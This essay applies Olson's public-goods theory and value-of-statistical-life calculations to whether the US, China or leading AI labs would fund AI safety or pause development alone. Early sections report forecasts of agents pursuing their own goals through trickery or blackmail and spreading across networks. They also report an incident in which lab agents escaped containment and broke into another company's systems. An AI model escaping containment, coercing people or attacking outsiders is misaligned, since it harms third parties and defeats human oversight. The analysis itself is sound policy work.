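# Whether the risk of extinction gives the leading AI powers and companies reason to supply safety alone

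## Background: AI safety as a public good and the actors who could supply it

Some of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think it could kill everyone or permanently escape human control. Preventing such a catastrophe would benefit everyone alive, whoever paid for it. Economists have long expected goods of this kind to be undersupplied, because each beneficiary would rather let others pay. The economist Mancur Olson described an exception in 1965, in which at least one member of a group gains enough from a shared good to supply some of it even while bearing the whole cost. Extinction looks like the extreme case of this exception. It would destroy a large country or company along with everyone else, so each seems to have enough reason to pay for prevention even if no one else does.

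The actors themselves mostly say otherwise. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." People far more worried about the risk than the US government is have reached a similar position. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to act as people intend) at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Yet Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that a pause by one company "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause by several companies in several countries. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company would hold back on its own as needed,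 but that "broader interventions are required". Either these people misjudge their own interest, or the size of the threat is not enough to give them reason to act alone.

### Public goods and free-riding

A street lamp on a lane shared by ten households is a public good because it has two properties. It is non-rival, meaning that one household's use of the light leaves just as much for the other nine, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can light the lane only for the households that paid. A household that uses the light but leaves its neighbours to pay for it is free-riding.

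Suppose the lamp costs $1,000 and each of the ten households values it at $300. The lane would gain $2,000 overall, but no household would buy the lamp alone. If one household values the light at $1,500, perhaps because someone there comes home late every night, it will buy the lamp and the other nine will get the light free.

The same two properties sort goods that cross borders. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues class an oil reserve as a private good, since its owner can keep others out and each barrel can be used only once. Satellite networks can exclude people who don't pay, but one customer's use doesn't leave less for others. Ocean fish stocks are open to all and easy to exhaust. A stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war are fully public goods. Blomquist and colleagues expect markets to undersupply AI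 safety, like other public goods, because a company pays the full cost of its precautions while much of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers.

### What the protection consists of

Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. The worst form it could take is human extinction, but people might also survive under systems they could not switch off.

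Favaro and Clark describe one way this could happen. AI companies already use AI for much of the work of building AI. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. A system that could design and train its successor without human help might pass on its faults. Rare misbehaviour in today's models could then compound over the generations, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Pachocki expects some agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, to pursue their own objectives and win people's cooperation through bargaining, trickery or blackmail. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described how agents could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks.

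A small precedent occurred in the summer of 2026, when, according to Curi and colleagues, OpenAI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he fears what a more capable swarm with the same faults could do, and thinks that within six to twelve months one might take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is a forecast, and even that outcome would fall far short of extinction. The incident itself shows only that agents built by a leading company can escape containment and attack outsiders without being told to.

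The public good here is a lower probability of catastrophe. If precautions taken in California make it less likely that everyone dies, they also reduce the risk to a farmer in Peru and to the staff of a rival laboratory in Hangzhou. Protecting one person leaves no less protection for others, and no company can limit the protection to people who pay for it.

Many of the inputs to this protection are not public goods. Blomquist and colleagues point out that chips, research funding and skilled staff are scarce, and that their owners can withhold them. Safety knowledge tends to spread once researchers have it, but governments may want to keep particular tools to themselves, because techniques that make AI safer often make it more capable too. Pachocki gives two examples. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began as alignment work and proved key to the first AI assistants. Monitoring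 a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent came out of advances in reasoning. A company that pays for such work recovers part of the cost through a better product, so it has more reason to do the work but less reason to share the results.

### Safety spending and restraint

"Supplying safety" can mean safety spending or restraint. Safety spending is the money, staff and computing power an actor puts into making AI safe, for example through alignment research and testing. Restraint means slowing, delaying or forgoing more capable AI for the sake of safety. Amodei makes the same distinction when he writes that investment in preventing risk is no longer enough, and that companies must also slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention can keep up.

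Some safety research costs very little. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on an open question in alignment, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured progress as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing. The method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so $18,000 is the cost of one good experiment and a poor guide to the cost of safety as a whole. Still, the experiment did not noticeably set Anthropic back in the race, and any competitor can build on the published result.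 In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents other companies' adoption of published safety methods as part of Anthropic's reason for existing.

Even a developer with no rivals would give up revenue by delaying its next system, along with whatever good that system might have done. The sums are large for the United States. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and a third of the country's wealth depends on the same shares.

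A second drawback of pausing is that rivals who continue may "inherit the lead", as Favaro and Clark put it. Those rivals also reduce what the pause achieves. If the least cautious developers use the time to catch up, the dangerous system still gets built, perhaps by one of them. Competition weakens the case for safety spending less than the case for pausing, although chips running safety tests can't be used to train the next model at the same time.

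How quickly others could catch up matters a good deal. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by four months since January 2026. If every developer of closed models stopped for six months and the open developers did not, open models would pass the closed ones after about four months. This assumes that open developers' progress doesn't depend on the leaders' advances, which is surely too generous to them. Amodei believes that a coordinated slowdown, by contrast, could give alignment research a year or two without companies losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. His proposal came with a request that Washington keep advanced chips from China, and Beijing's response was hostile, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s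 AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) lays out the argument that American discussions of the subject keep returning to: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control; it can't slow down unless China does; China won't; therefore America can't. But nothing physically prevents a government from halting development on its own territory. The claim that America can't slow down unless China does is true only if America would lose more than it would gain by slowing alone.

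### The candidates

Only a few actors are large enough that they might have reason to supply safety alone. They are the governments of the United States and China and the leading AI companies, meaning the few able to build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. AI development takes place in a handful of countries, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States and China far ahead of the rest.

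Computing power is the easiest part of their position to measure. Epoch AI converts the world's AI chips into equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100, and adds up how many each owner has. By the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. The data miss some chips, but hardly enough to change the overall pattern.

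Anthropic and OpenAI are not among the five owners. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that most of the world's AI computing power was probably used outside the leading developers, though Anthropic and OpenAI were adding capacity faster than the world as a whole. No single developer could therefore take most of that computing power out of the race by stopping. The US government has legal authority over all five owners as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is the only actor that could slow most frontier AI development by its own decision. It shows no wish to do so. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar 2026) says Trump sees AI as a contest with China and regards the calls for restraint as overblown or self-serving.

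China's government could halt the main pursuers. Since the most capable models are American, this would leave the frontier where it is, but it would remove the reason Bessent gives for pressing on. Beijing has not offered to do this. Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that officials pushed back on the idea of a slowdown, while Chinese technologists and policy experts were sceptical but did not reject it. Ignorance of the danger does not seem to explain the official position. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, pointed to a November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that AI could threaten human survival but did not call for slowing down.

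The companies have the least power but know the technology best. Each can decide how to train, test and release its own models, and can publish what it learns. None can bind a competitor, and OpenAI has argued that democratic governments should set the rules, "not private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Still, a single company can show limited restraint, as OpenAI did when it paused parts of its work on new models after the Hugging Face incident.

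### What must hold for one of them to act alone

Whether an actor has reason to pay for safety on its own depends on its stake, the risk reduction and the cost. The stake is what the actor would lose in a catastrophe, as it values the loss. The risk reduction is how much its effort lowers the total probability of catastrophe, given what everyone else is doing. The stake multiplied by the risk reduction is the most the effort is worth to the actor, so the cost has to be lower than that.

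As an invented example, suppose a government values its own escape from catastrophe at $100 trillion. A research programme that lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 10,000 is then worth $10 billion to it. If the programme costs $1 billion, the government should pay for it even if no other country contributes, though it would still prefer that somebody else paid. A pause that would cost the same government $1 trillion in lost growth and position is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability by more than one in 100, a hundred times the reduction from the research programme, even while rivals continue developing AI.

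The threat of extinction makes the stake very large but doesn't settle the other two quantities. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a great power might improve everyone's safety while pursuing its own interests, for instance by enforcing standards that also protect its technological advantage. But its uncoordinated moves might equally well provoke its rivals into racing harder, which would cancel part of the risk reduction. If the provocation is strong enough, the total risk rises, and then no stake, however large, gives the great power a reason to act.

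## Olson's condition for a privileged group

The rule that an actor has reason to pay alone when its own gain exceeds the whole cost comes from Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*. Olson argued that members of a large group will free-ride even when they all want the good and agree on how to get it. He was responding to political scientists and sociologists who assumed that people with a common interest would organise to pursue it. Patriotism doesn't solve the problem. No major state in modern history has supported itself on voluntary contributions, which is why states levy taxes. Olson also worked out the conditions under which some small groups are exceptions.

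Let T be the amount of a public good that a group obtains and C the cost of obtaining it. That amount is worth V to the group as a whole and Vᵢ to one member, i. The member's fraction of the benefit, Fᵢ, is Vᵢ divided by V.

Olson's example is a group of property owners who lobby for a tax rebate. To put numbers on it, suppose they own property assessed at $100 million, including one estate assessed at $40 million. A rebate of half a cent on the dollar is worth $500,000 to the group and $200,000 to the estate's owner. If the lobbying costs $150,000, the estate's owner should pay for all of it and will come out $50,000 ahead.

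Olson's condition is that, for some amount of the good, Vᵢ is greater than C. Dividing both sides by V gives the form he preferred:

Fᵢ > C/V

In the example, 0.4 is greater than 0.3. For AI safety, Vᵢ is the actor's stake multiplied by how much its effort reduces the risk.

The condition need only hold for some amount of the good, and it may well fail for others. Even a campaign for a tiny rebate needs an office and a lobbyist, so the first unit is expensive. Very ambitious demands provoke resistance, so the last units are expensive too. An actor might therefore have good reason to supply an amount in between, but no reason to supply a little or a great deal.

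### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

A group is privileged if at least one member meets this condition. Olson says there is a presumption that such a group will get some of the good, and it may do so without any agreement or organisation.

In an intermediate group, no member would gain by supplying the good alone, but the group is small enough that each member notices whether another is contributing. If one stops, the others may stop too, and fear of this may or may not keep everyone contributing. Olson thought that theory could not settle the outcome in general, but that such a group would get none of the good without at least some tacit coordination.

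In a latent group, no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to any other member. Nobody reacts when one member fails to contribute, so nobody contributes, however valuable the good is to the group. Only coercion or a reward reserved for contributors will change that. Olson called these "selective incentives". A trade union uses one when it makes membership a condition of employment.

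The billions of people whom AI might kill are a latent group, but the governments and leading AI companies are not, since they watch one another closely. If none of them meets Olson's condition, they form an intermediate group, and safety depends on whether they can coordinate. The same actors can be a privileged group for alignment research and an intermediate group for a pause.

A privileged group can still fail to supply the good when several members would each be willing to supply it alone, because each may hold back in the belief that another will step in. Olson mentions this in a footnote and doubts that all of them would keep making the mistake permanently. That is reasonable for tax rebates, where the owners can try again next year, but less reassuring for extinction, because the members might not survive long enough to correct the mistake.

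### How much a lone supplier provides

A member who meets the condition still has to decide how much to buy. It will keep going as long as the next unit brings it more than the unit costs. Its own gain from that unit is only its fraction of the group's gain, so it stops where

Fᵢ × dV/dT = dC/dT

Here dV/dT is what one more unit is worth to the group, and dC/dT is what one more unit costs. The group would do best if supply continued until dV/dT equals dC/dT. The lone supplier stops earlier because it does not count the next unit's benefit to everyone else.

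Suppose that T units of the good are worth 40√T to the group and cost T. The square root represents diminishing returns, since four times as many units bring only twice the benefit. The group's net gain is greatest at 400 units, where the marginal benefit, 20/√T, equals the marginal cost of 1. Those 400 units are worth 800 and cost 400.

One member receives 60% of the benefit, another 30%, and the rest share 10%. Acting alone, the largest member receives a benefit of 24√T and stops at 144 units, where its marginal benefit, 12/√T, equals the marginal cost of 1. If the 30% member were the only possible supplier, its marginal benefit would be 6/√T and it would stop at 36 units. With this curve, the fraction of the optimum that a lone supplier provides is the square of its share of the benefit, so a member with 60% of the benefit provides 36% of the optimum and one with 30% provides 9%.

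The group gets 144 units in total, not 144 plus 36. Once the largest member has supplied 144, another unit would bring the 30% member only half of what it costs, so that member adds nothing and gets a benefit of 144 for free. The largest member gets a benefit of 288 but has paid 144, so both come out ahead by 144. Olson called this a tendency towards the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he meant no moral judgement by the word.

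The largest member can't easily make the others contribute. It could threaten to supply less unless they do, but it would suffer most if it carried out the threat, and the others know this. A government that abandoned AI safety research because its rivals wouldn't pay a share would endanger itself. In *Collective action* (2008), an entry for a dictionary of economics, Olson acknowledged that the result is less extreme in practice. Paying for the good leaves the largest member poorer and so less willing to buy more of it, while the free-riders have money to spare and may add something. He still thought that large members carried a disproportionate burden in military alliances and international organisations.

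How much the shortfall matters depends on which units are not supplied. In the example, the early units do the most good, so the 60% member's 144 units give the group a net gain of 336 out of a possible 400. The 30% member's 36 units would give the group a net gain of 204.

But even a member with 1% of the benefit would buy something here, because the first small amount costs so little relative to what it achieves. It would buy 0.04 units, one ten-thousandth of the optimum, and the group would still count as privileged. A privileged group will probably get some of the good, but the amount may be far too small. A government could satisfy Olson's condition by paying for one small safety institute and still leave almost all the worthwhile work undone.

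### Goods that are useless in small amounts

Olson knew that many public goods are lumpy, like a bridge, which is useless when half built. Lumpiness changes what a lone supplier will do. Suppose that any amount below some threshold is worth nothing, while amounts at or above it are worth 40√T, as before. The table shows what each of the two larger members would supply if it had to act alone.

| Smallest amount that works | Member with 30% of the benefit | Member with 60% of the benefit |
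|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 36 | 144 |
| 100 | 100 | 144 |
| 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 900 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold can increase supply. When the minimum is 100 units, the 30% member can no longer stop at 36. It must choose between nothing and 100 units, and it buys the 100 because they are worth 120 to it. When the minimum is 400, which is the group optimum, the 60% member buys all 400 because they are worth 480 to it.

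A higher minimum has the opposite effect. If the minimum is 900 units, the good is worth 1,200 to the group but only 720 to its largest member, and nobody buys it. The largest member won't buy the good alone once the minimum passes 576, although the group as a whole would gain from any minimum up to 1,600. Between those two figures, only several members acting together could supply the good.

Alignment research probably has a low threshold, since a better test or training method helps somewhat even while other problems remain. Someone who thinks that only a complete solution would prevent extinction should put the threshold much higher. Restraint seems to have a higher threshold than research. If the necessary safety work takes a year, a one-month pause may achieve almost nothing, so an actor that can pause for only a month has little reason to begin.

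### Whether it matters how many others would die

Olson concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests." His reasoning relies on each member getting a smaller fraction of the benefit as the group grows. A smaller fraction means a smaller gain only when the members divide the benefit, as heirs divide an estate. Preventing extinction benefits all of humanity, but protection from extinction is non-rival. One person's benefit doesn't reduce another's, so the size of the group doesn't make each member's gain smaller.

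Olson's condition requires only that one member's gain, Vᵢ, exceed the cost, C, so it does not depend on the number of other beneficiaries. If the number of beneficiaries doubles while Vᵢ and C stay the same, the group's benefit, V, doubles. The member's fraction of that benefit and C/V both halve, so if the condition held before, it still holds.

In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), the sociologists Oliver and Marwell used a purchase of their own to make the same point. The software they needed came with a licence that covered their university's whole computer. Other people could use it at no cost to them, so they bought it and put it in a public file. They concluded that the dilemma in supplying public goods is real, but that it comes from the high cost of the goods and not from the number of people who share them.

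Extinction is a nearly pure case of a harm that is no smaller for each victim when others share it. The Chinese government would lose just as much in a catastrophe if it also killed every American. No actor therefore has reason to treat its own stake as small because the world's population is large. A leader who cared only about staying ahead of rivals might disagree, and find shared ruin easier to accept than defeat.

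The gap between what a lone supplier provides and what would be best for everyone grows with the number of beneficiaries. In the square-root example, suppose enough outsiders join the group to double its total benefit to 80√T, while the largest member's own benefit stays at 24√T. That member still supplies 144 units, but the optimum rises from 400 to 1,600, so the member now supplies 9% of the optimum, down from 36%. A country that counts only its own citizens' lives would fall short in the same way, even if it valued those lives fully.

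In a footnote, Olson conceded that a single member might supply some of a public good to a very large group if the good were worth thousands or millions of times its cost. He called the case "surely empirically trivial" and added that the member would supply only a minute fraction of the optimal amount. He had lobbies and trade unions in mind. The case is not trivial when everyone's life is threatened, but his warning about undersupply still applies.

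More developers can make safety too expensive for one actor to supply, even though protecting more people doesn't raise its cost. Oliver and Marwell observe that the cost of cleaning up pollution rises roughly in line with the number of polluters. Similarly, an alignment method costs the same to discover whether it protects one country or all of them, but every additional company able to build a dangerous system must also adopt it, which adds to the cost.

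Economists and political scientists have disputed Olson's claim about group size on more general grounds. Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, used Olson's framework and found that the total supply of a public good rises with group size when newcomers take nothing from existing members, but falls when members compete for a fixed benefit, as firms do for sales in a market. This corrects Olson's claim about the total amount supplied, but not his point that a larger group can fall further below its optimum.

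In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), Esteban and Ray model several groups competing for a prize, with each group's chance of winning equal to its share of everyone's total effort. They prove that if each member's marginal cost of effort rises at least in proportion to the effort, larger groups are more likely to win even when the members must divide the prize among themselves. Under that condition, many small contributions cost much less in total than a few large ones. Esteban and Ray explicitly leave out members who might pay for everything alone, so their result doesn't test privileged groups, but it suggests why acting alone may be an expensive way to supply safety. A country that tries to do all the world's alignment research will have to hire less suitable researchers once it has hired its best ones, while good people elsewhere work on something else.

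Experiments have also cast doubt on the claim. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* describes laboratory tests in which groups of up to 100 people supplied a public good much as small groups did, although each person's contribution made almost no difference. People evidently don't always free-ride when Olson's logic implies they should. Governments and companies may not be as generous as volunteers in a laboratory, so a case for acting alone is safer if it doesn't depend on their generosity.

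### From small groups to great powers

Kindleberger, an economic historian, applied a version of this argument to states. In 1973 he proposed that the Great Depression was so deep and long because no country took responsibility for the world economy. Britain was no longer able to, and the United States was not yet willing. He wanted a leading country to keep its market open to imports, lend abroad when times were bad, and provide emergency money in a crisis. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008) explains that Kindleberger regarded the resulting stability as a public good that would be in short supply without a dominant power, or hegemon, to provide it. In his words, "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer." Scholars later named this idea hegemonic stability theory.

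The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner developed a more coercive version of the theory, in which the hegemon acts out of self-interest and may force others to pay, for example by threatening to cut off trade. This matters for Olson's condition because a large member can't credibly threaten to stop supplying a good that it needs itself, but it can threaten to withhold something else. If the others then contribute, the large member's cost falls, and it may find it worthwhile to supply a good that it couldn't have justified paying for alone.

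The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. In Krasner's own study of trade from 1820 to the 1970s, it explained only three of the six periods. The economist Barry Eichengreen compared the classical gold standard, the interwar years and the postwar Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, and found evidence for and against the theory. Cohen reads Eichengreen's results as showing that hegemony was neither necessary nor sufficient for the rise or fall of these monetary systems.

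Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, objected to the logic as well. The argument for a single leader works only if the good is public and states cannot act collectively. Snidal thought the second assumption was likely to fail, which would make leadership by one power a special case of international cooperation. A dominant state also does not necessarily meet Olson's condition, since the United States could dominate AI development and still lose more from restraint than it gains.

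Using simple formal models, Snidal showed that a hegemon's decline may even leave everyone better off and divide the costs more fairly. The square-root example suggests how. As long as the 60% member pays, the others have no reason to contribute. If it became unwilling to pay for everything, the others would have to share the cost or go without, and by sharing it they might supply more than the largest member did. A smaller American lead in AI would therefore not necessarily mean less safety, though it might intensify the race.

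## What avoiding extinction is worth to one country

Even a government that ignored foreigners and future generations would have its own living citizens to protect. Economists can value that protection with the methods governments already use for road safety and air pollution. By those methods, a large country would gain from funding a good deal of safety research even if no other country contributed. The costs and benefits of restraining its own AI development alone are much more evenly balanced.

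### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the amount officials use to value preventing one expected death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. This figure doesn't measure what any of them would pay to escape certain death.

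Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from surveys or from behaviour. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, American agencies rely mainly on the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Many economists still use $10 million, which is now a cautious figure for the United States.

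### The break-even for the United States

The United States has about 340 million people. At $10 million each, their lives are worth $3,400 trillion, more than a hundred times the country's annual GDP. If that is what the United States would lose from extinction, lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion to the country.

Two illustrative costs show what this implies. A research programme that costs $0.3 trillion, about 1% of a year's GDP, breaks even at a risk reduction of

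0.3 / 3,400 ≈ 0.00009

or about 0.009 percentage points, one chance in 11,000. Forgoing an economic and strategic advantage worth $30 trillion, about a year's GDP, takes a reduction of about 0.9 points. Nobody knows what a real pause would cost, and the thresholds rise and fall in proportion to the cost. At the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per life, they fall to about 0.006 and 0.6 points.

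Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% should therefore favour the research programme if it would remove about a hundredth of that risk. They should favour the $30 trillion sacrifice only if it would remove almost nine-tenths of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should favour the sacrifice if it would remove about a tenth of the risk. All this assumes that the effort still works when rivals carry on.

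### How much risk money can remove

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, begins by comparing AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce that risk might seem reasonable.

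The comparison is suggestive at best. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. People who stayed away from restaurants in 2020 were also mainly protecting themselves, so while the pandemic shows that people will give up a lot to stay alive, it is weaker evidence that they will pay for protection everyone gets.

The value of a statistical life gives a firmer starting point. At $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US GDP per person of about $85,000. The payment would protect the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years, so it needn't come out of one year's income. Spread over two decades, it is roughly 5% of GDP a year. But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole 1% risk, and spending might remove only part of it.

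To allow for this, Jones models a country that faces a single danger at the end of a ten-year period. If it spends x, the probability of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α determines how fast spending removes that share. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. These numbers are guesses, since nobody has measured how well such spending works.

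Jones calculates that this country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects this result.

| Assumption | Best annual spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
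| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years, not 10 | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with random values, varying the risk from zero to 2% and the share of it that spending could remove from none to all. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the rest it was almost always zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Jones kept the main conclusion in a later version, a chapter in a book on the economics of AI. Gilson (2026) reported in January that Jones's modelling pointed to spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

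These percentages look too high. In the baseline, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model treats ten years of income as one unit but values life in multiples of a single year's consumption, so it counts only about a tenth of the cost. With the full cost included, the baseline country should spend nothing, because even its first and most productive dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The average from the simulations has the same error.

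The $100,000 figure doesn't depend on this part of the model, and modest spending can still pass the test. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $3 trillion and pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.09 percentage points. That is about one-eleventh of the risk if the risk is 1%, and less than a hundredth if it is above 10%, as Hubinger believes.

Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic about what money can achieve. They estimate that a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion and lower the chance of a global catastrophe (one that kills at least 5 billion people) by at least 0.1 percentage points. Per dollar, that is more than twenty times the risk reduction in Jones's baseline. They defend the 0.1-point figure as modest, because the programme would have to prevent a catastrophe in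 only one of every 1,000 ways the decade might go.

Shulman and Thornley's other inputs are deliberately cautious. If a catastrophe would kill five of the world's nine billion people, reducing its risk by 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, discounted by 7% a year. That leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today. The benefit still exceeds the cost. With what they consider more reasonable inputs (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%), the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

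The itemised costs come to about $320 billion. Nearly all of that is for protection against pandemics, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The calculation therefore doesn't show that hundreds of billions for AI safety would be well spent, but it suggests that a smaller programme would be very good value. On the same cautious inputs, and counting only Americans alive today, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.002 percentage points, or one in 50,000.

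Shulman and Thornley also apply this method to a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition that splits the cost.

### Why future generations add little to the case for basic measures

Many longtermists, who think the long-run future matters enormously, want to prevent extinction mainly for the sake of people who could live later. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need this reason to take basic measures. In their view, the most effective measures are already worth their cost because they protect people alive today, and counting future people would only justify adding less effective ones.

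Later measures also achieve less because they overlap with earlier ones. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 1% risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pathogens, the product of a 10% chance that a pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in catastrophe. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and a system for detecting new pathogens would halve the second. Whichever measure came first would remove half a percentage point of risk, and the other would remove only a quarter of a point.

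The argument is convincing for research and monitoring, but less so for restraint. Shulman and Thornley think only a strong longtermist would adopt certain costly policies, such as slowing technologies that pose even a very small existential risk, and they expect voters to reject them. A government that considers only people alive today may therefore exercise much less restraint than would be best for future generations.

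### The break-even for China

China has about four times as many people as the United States, but a lower value per life, because people with less money pay less to avoid risk. A doctoral dissertation, *Essays on the Value of Health Risks*, used wages in dangerous jobs to estimate this value at about $1.7 million. In *Why the value of reducing health risks in China is rising*, the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, reports an estimate by Jin and colleagues of 5.54 million yuan. It converts this to $1.58 million, using about 3.5 yuan to the dollar, presumably to reflect lower Chinese prices. At a market exchange rate of about 7, the figure is nearer $0.8 million.

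| | Value per life | Value of all lives | Risk reduction that justifies $0.3 trillion | Risk reduction that justifies $30 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 340 million people | $10 million | $3,400 trillion | 0.009 points | 0.9 points |
| China, 1.4 billion people | $1.6 million | $2,240 trillion | 0.013 points | 1.3 points |
| China, at market exchange rates | $0.8 million | $1,120 trillion | 0.027 points | 2.7 points |

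Measured in yuan to avoid the problem of exchange rates, Chinese lives are worth about 7,800 trillion in total, and China's GDP is roughly 140 trillion. Spending 1% of a year's GDP would break even if it reduced the risk of extinction by 0.018 percentage points, and giving up a full year's GDP would require a reduction of 1.8 points. Both thresholds are about twice the American ones. China's case for acting alone is therefore slightly weaker than America's, though the value Chinese people place on safety has been rising.

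A research programme costs about the same whoever pays for it, so a small country, with fewer lives of its own at stake, needs a larger reduction in risk to justify the spending. Even at $10 million per life, a country of six million people would need a reduction of 0.5 percentage points to justify spending $0.3 trillion.

### Small risks and the death of a whole nation

These calculations multiply a value that people place on small risks by an entire population. The result can look absurd, since $3,400 trillion is nearly three times what the United States would produce in 40 years at its present rate. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) warns that adding up the value of a statistical life across a country may not give a sensible total, and that this value doesn't measure what people would pay to avoid certain death. *Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic, and at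 Gunpoint* (Hugonnier and colleagues, 2018) estimated that an average person would pay at most $447,000 to avoid certain death, compared with a value of a statistical life of $8.4 million.

Even to avoid certain death, people can't pay more than they have. If $447,000 were the right value for each American, the country's stake would be about $150 trillion, and the thresholds would rise to 0.2 and 20 percentage points. Almost no one could then justify restraint costing about $30 trillion.

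But a government that funds AI safety is paying for a small reduction in the risk of extinction, not for rescue from certain death. Each citizen's own risk of dying falls by the same amount, whether or not everyone else would die too. A reduction of 0.009 percentage points is slightly less than one in 10,000 per person, about the size of risk typical of these studies. Martin and Pindyck apply the value of a statistical life to severe pandemics for the same reason.

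Larger reductions in risk are worth less per unit because people start to run out of money. *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* (Hammitt, 2020) models someone with $60,000 and a value of a statistical life of $10 million. This person would pay at a rate of $9.9 million per life for a reduction of one in 10,000, $9.2 million for one in 1,000 and $4.9 million for one in 100. This hardly changes the threshold for the research programme, but the $30 trillion sacrifice comes to about $88,000 per American, which is more than the person in the model has. Hammitt finds even the model's figure of $48,600 for removing a 1% risk implausible, since American households with similar incomes spend $54,000 a year in total.

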